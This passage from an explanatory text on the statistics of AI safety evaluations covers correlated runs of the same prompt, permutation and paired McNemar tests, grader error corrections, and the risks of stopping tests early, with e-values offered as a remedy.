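None of these corrections helps if the new version is slightly worse in many categories. Suppose it has two failures in each of six categories and the old version has none. Fisher's p-value is 0.50 in every category, so no procedure will flag any of them. Pooling the categories gives 12 failures against 0 and a p-value of 0.0005. Similarly, the nine contrasts in *Auditing a Moving Target* were non-significant one by one, but a joint test of all nine gave p = 0.005. A team can test the pooled count for an overall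 regression and the separate categories to locate it, dividing the 5% significance level between the two in advance.

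## When runs are not independent

Every p-value so far depends on the runs being independent, meaning that a failure in one run doesn't change the probability of a failure in another. Exact tests require independence as much as the chi-squared approximation does. Fisher's test gives p = 0.062 for 0 failures against 5 because it treats the five failures as separate coin flips. If all five came from one prompt that the evaluator ran ten times, they may amount to only one flip.

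Evaluators often sample each prompt several times, because a model's output varies from run to run, and count every sample as a run. A table of counts for 1,000 runs doesn't show whether they came from 1,000 prompts run once each or 100 prompts run ten times each.

### What ten runs of one prompt are worth

If each prompt has its own failure probability, two runs of the same prompt are correlated because they share that probability. The correlation, ρ, is the variance of the prompts' failure probabilities divided by p(1 − p), the variance of a single run, where p is the overall failure rate. It is 0 if all prompts are equally likely to fail and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never fails.

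The variance of the number of failures in m runs of one prompt is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

variance = m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent runs. The bracket is the variance inflation, or design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With 10 runs per prompt and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 1,000 runs give about as much information as 270 independent ones. Dividing the running example's X² by 3.7 lowers it from 5.01 to 1.35 and raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.24.

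Repeating the same prompts soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.3, repeated runs of one prompt give at most as much information as 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent runs. With a budget of 1,000 runs, it is much better to run 1,000 different prompts once each than 100 prompts ten times each.

Correlations this large occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Answers to different prompts can also be correlated if evaluators write the prompts from a few templates. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, many questions come from the same underlying rule. The correlation within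 a rule was about 0.9, and treating the questions as independent made a p-value about three times too small.

Kaur warns against entering the effective number of runs into an exact test, because exact methods need whole numbers of independent trials. Five failures in 1,000 runs would become 1.35 failures in 270. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure probability vary between prompts.

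### How unevenly failures fall

The most detailed evidence on safety failures comes from *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026). It tested two small open models on 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark organised by risk category, running each prompt five times and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times. The last row below is a direct calculation.

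| | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 runs per prompt | 0.63% | 7.50% |
| Failure rate, 150 runs per prompt | 0.63% | 7.54% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 84 | 771 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 290 | 1,554 |
| Prompts expected to fail in 150 runs if all were equally risky | about 3,490 | practically all 5,694 |

Gemma's failures fell on a twelfth as many prompts as they would have if all prompts were equally risky. The five-run experiment also gives a rough minimum for ρ. Gemma had about 179 failures on 84 prompts. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, with two or three on each of those prompts, ρ would be about 0.29, so 0.3 is not pessimistic for these data. However, neither model is at the current frontier, and the experiments used a low sampling temperature, which tends to make repeated outputs more alike. Evaluators with several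 runs per prompt can estimate ρ from their own logs.

Earlier work found the same concentration of failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), four models answered about 225 prompts three times each, and 14.4% of the runs failed. If each run had failed independently with that probability, 63% of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures. Instead, 81.7% had none, while several prompts failed all three times. A longer account, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), ran 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature zero. It treats runs as independent but acknowledges that this may understate the uncertainty.

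Published results often leave out what a reader would need to correct for correlated runs. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card reports how many prompts failed, not how many responses did. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%, but a reader can't calculate the share of responses that fail, which is what users would experience. None of the nine such disclosures Kaur reviewed reported how strongly runs were correlated.

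### Five failures on one prompt

Suppose the running example came from 100 prompts, each run ten times on each version. The new version's five failures might be on five different prompts or all on one. The G-test, Pearson's test and Fisher's test each give the same result in both cases, because they use only the totals.

A permutation test can account for dependence between runs of the same prompt if it moves whole prompts. For each prompt, the analyst either keeps the version labels or swaps them for all 20 runs together. If the versions are interchangeable, every pattern of swaps is equally likely. When all five failures come from one version and fall on five different prompts, the swaps act like five coin flips, so the p-value is 0.062, as in Fisher's test. When all five fall on one prompt, either labeling puts them all in a single version, so the p-value is 1.

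The number of failing prompts, rather than the number of failures, now limits how small this test's p-value can be. At least six prompts must differ between model versions for the p-value to fall below 0.05, however many times the team runs each prompt.

A p-value of 1 may seem a strange verdict on a prompt that failed in none of the old version's ten runs and five of the new version's. It answers the question of whether the new version is worse on prompts of this kind in general, and one prompt can't settle that. Whether behaviour changed on this particular prompt is another matter. Repeated runs of a fixed prompt can reasonably count as independent, and Fisher's test on 0 in 10 against 5 in 10 gives 0.033. The team should report both results, since a prompt that now fails half the time may be the most important thing the evaluation found. (If the team picked this prompt out after seeing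 the results, it also needs a correction for many comparisons.)

The variance inflation factor of 3.7 applies in full when each version gets its own prompts, as when an automated attacker writes new ones for every test. When both versions get the same prompts, a risky prompt tends to raise both counts, so much of the variation cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* did not apply its between-prompt correction when comparing models, because every model had answered every prompt and the correction would have gone in the wrong direction.

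A common alternative to permutation is the clustered standard error, which Evan Miller recommended for language model evaluations in 2024. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average of s over all n runs, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs on the same prompt. Runs that fail together add to the sum and increase the standard error. According to Chandrahas, Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the ordinary ones.

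But the clustered p-value still comes from the normal curve, which works badly when few prompts fail:

| Where the five failures fall | Fisher's test on the totals | Clustered standard error | Swapping whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts, one failure each | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.062 |
| One prompt, five failures | 0.062 | 0.31 | 1 |

In the second row, the clustered method would give 0.31 whether there was one failure or ten, as long as they were all on the same prompt. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, nominal 5% tests give false alarms 8–12% of the time. The 100 prompts here meet that minimum, but 99 or 95 of them have no failures and contribute almost nothing. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and found that clustered intervals, like ordinary ones, missed the true value too often when there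 was little data.

Permutation can also handle other links between runs. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested pairs of models on 40 physically impossible engineering designs. To compare two answer formats, they kept both models' results on each design together in the permutation, because the design could affect both.

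### When both versions face the same prompts

Running each prompt once per version avoids repeated runs, but the versions' results are still linked through the prompts they share. Here the link is useful. Suppose the old version fails on 6 of 1,000 prompts and the new version fails on 11, including the same 6:

| | New version fails | New version doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 6 | 0 |
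| Old version doesn't fail | 5 | 989 |

Fisher's test on 6 failures against 11 gives a p-value of 0.33, and the G-test and Pearson's test both give about 0.22. None of these tests takes into account that the new version failed in all six cases where the old one failed, and in five others.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed a test for paired results like these in 1947. It leaves out the 6 prompts on which both versions failed and the 989 on which neither did. If the versions are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that failed on any of the remaining five prompts. The new version was the one that failed on all five, so the exact p-value is again 0.062.

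Pairing helps more when the versions share more failures. If they had only five in common, one prompt would have improved and six would have got worse, giving a p-value of 0.125. With none in common, McNemar's test would compare 6 with 11 and give 0.33, the same as Fisher's. A team that has kept the results for each prompt therefore loses nothing here by using the paired test.

McNemar's test also has approximate and exact versions, which can disagree. His original statistic is the squared difference between the two counts of differing prompts, divided by their sum. Here that is 25/5 = 5, which gives a p-value of 0.025 under the chi-squared approximation. Chandrahas's software uses the exact version when fewer than 25 prompts differ. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a safety audit, reports an exact McNemar p-value of 0.0535 for one comparison and a bootstrap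 interval for the same difference that just excludes zero.

Kübler and colleagues detect degraded models with a one-sided exact McNemar test. Their experiments covered 25,282 benchmark questions, each scored right or wrong. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B, or moving it to other hardware or software that should give identical results, changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. The test flagged none of these runs as degraded, because about as many answers improved as got worse.

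Storing part of the model's working memory at lower precision changed about 9% of the scores and lowered accuracy by 0.79 percentage points. This implies that roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 0.00002. For a larger model, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, with p = 0.025. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the paper flags a model if any of three tests is significant at 5%, which guarantees only that the false-alarm rate stays below 15%.

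The paper also recommends dropping questions whose scores rarely change, since they add cost but no information about a difference. In one benchmark, the scores on 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed over ten noisy runs, and removing those questions kept most of the ones that mattered. This advice would be risky for rare failures. In Broadwater and Broadwater's Gemma experiment, 5,610 prompts had no failures in their first five runs, and 84 had at least one. Of the 290 prompts that failed in the later 150 runs, 214 came from the group with no early failures, so a team that had kept only the other 84 prompts would have missed them.

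### When the grader is wrong as often as the model fails

A language model usually decides whether a run counts as a failure. If θ is the true failure rate, Se the share of true failures that the grader flags, and f the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake, then:

reported rate = Se × θ + f × (1 − θ)

When failures are rare, nearly all runs are safe, and the second term can exceed the first. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) checked two graders against human labels and found 3 false positives in 200 trials for Claude Opus and 1 in 200 for GPT-5.5. The study could treat these errors as negligible, but even the lower rate is twice the failure rate in the running example.

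Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 0.25% to 0.50% between versions, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe runs. The reported rates are then 0.70% and 0.90%. With 1,000 runs per version, the expected counts are about 7 and 9 flagged runs, a difference that would not be statistically significant in any of these tests.

Missed failures distort a comparison less. If the grader misses the same share of failures for both versions, the ratio of the two counts stays the same on average, though the test loses power. But a team can read too much into a count of zero. The graders in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in a set of deployed agents. If a grader caught a fifth of failures, no flags in 1,000 runs would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.5%, compared with 0.30% for a grader that caught them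 all.

False positives that are equally common for both versions make a real difference harder to detect, but they don't create a false one. A change in style can, if it leads the grader to wrongly flag one version more often. For example, a new version that repeats a harmful request before refusing it might attract more false flags, and the test would then detect a difference in how the grader responds rather than in safety.

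Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (Se − f)

It is hard to measure f precisely. One false positive in 200 safe runs gives a 95% interval for f of about 0.01% to 2.8%. For a reported rate of 0.70%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from below zero to 0.86%. Even with no false positives, it would take about 1,200 safe runs to show that f is below 0.25%. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses its corrected rates only as a check on the main results.

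To validate the grader, Broadwater and Broadwater had one person score 200 responses without seeing its labels. The grader had flagged 90 of them, including 17 of the 104 that the person considered safe, a false-positive rate of 16%. That rate can't apply to the full experiment, in which the grader flagged only 0.63% of Gemma's runs. The sample must have contained a much higher share of failures and difficult cases, so we can't use it to estimate how many flags in the full experiment were mistaken. The grader may repeatedly misjudge responses to some of the 290 failing prompts.

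When failures are rare, people can read every flagged run without knowing which version produced it. In the example above, that means reading about 16 transcripts. This removes most false positives but doesn't find the failures the grader missed. Asking the same grader again helps much less, because it repeats its errors. On the main benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten gradings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent gradings.

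### Stopping when a failure appears

The tests are also valid only if the number of runs does not depend on the results. A team that tests a version until its first failure will tend to overestimate the failure rate. If the true rate is 0.25%, the first failure comes after 400 runs on average, but it often comes much sooner, and a first failure on run 20 gives an estimate of 5%. If the team repeated this procedure many times, its estimates would average 1.5%, six times the true rate.

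Rerunning a test until a batch shows no failures can hide a real failure rate. A version with a failure rate of 0.25% has only an 8% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. Over ten such batches, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to 57%.

Testing for significance repeatedly as failures accumulate raises the false-alarm rate, even with a conservative test. Suppose a team alternates runs of two equally safe versions, applies Fisher's test after every failure, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05. By direct calculation, the probability of a false alarm is 5.5% by the ninth failure and 10.7% by the twentieth. A single test at the twentieth failure would have a false-alarm rate of 4.1%.

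Broadwater suggests budgeting repeated sampling by no longer running a prompt once its estimated failure rate has settled. When failures are rare, the first runs often all pass, so the estimate looks settled at zero from the start. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and finish them, but *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that budgets and withdrawn models routinely cut evaluations short. Another option is an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20, so the team can check after every run and stop whenever it likes. *Bayes, E-values and Testing*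 (2026) sets out the result behind this bound, Ville's inequality.

To watch for a fivefold rise in the failure rate, the team alternates runs of the two versions and starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 5/3 each time the new version fails and by 1/3 each time the old one does. If the versions are equally safe, these multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. If only the new version fails, five failures bring the stake to 12.9 and six bring it to 21.4, which is enough to report a regression at the 5% level. A one-sided Fisher test with a fixed number of runs needs five, so the team needs one extra failure in exchange for being able to stop at any time. If the old version has failed once, the team's test needs nine failures of the new version, and the Fisher test needs seven.

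The bets still have to be independent. If each prompt is run many times, one risky prompt could multiply the stake repeatedly, so the team should place one bet on each prompt's combined result.
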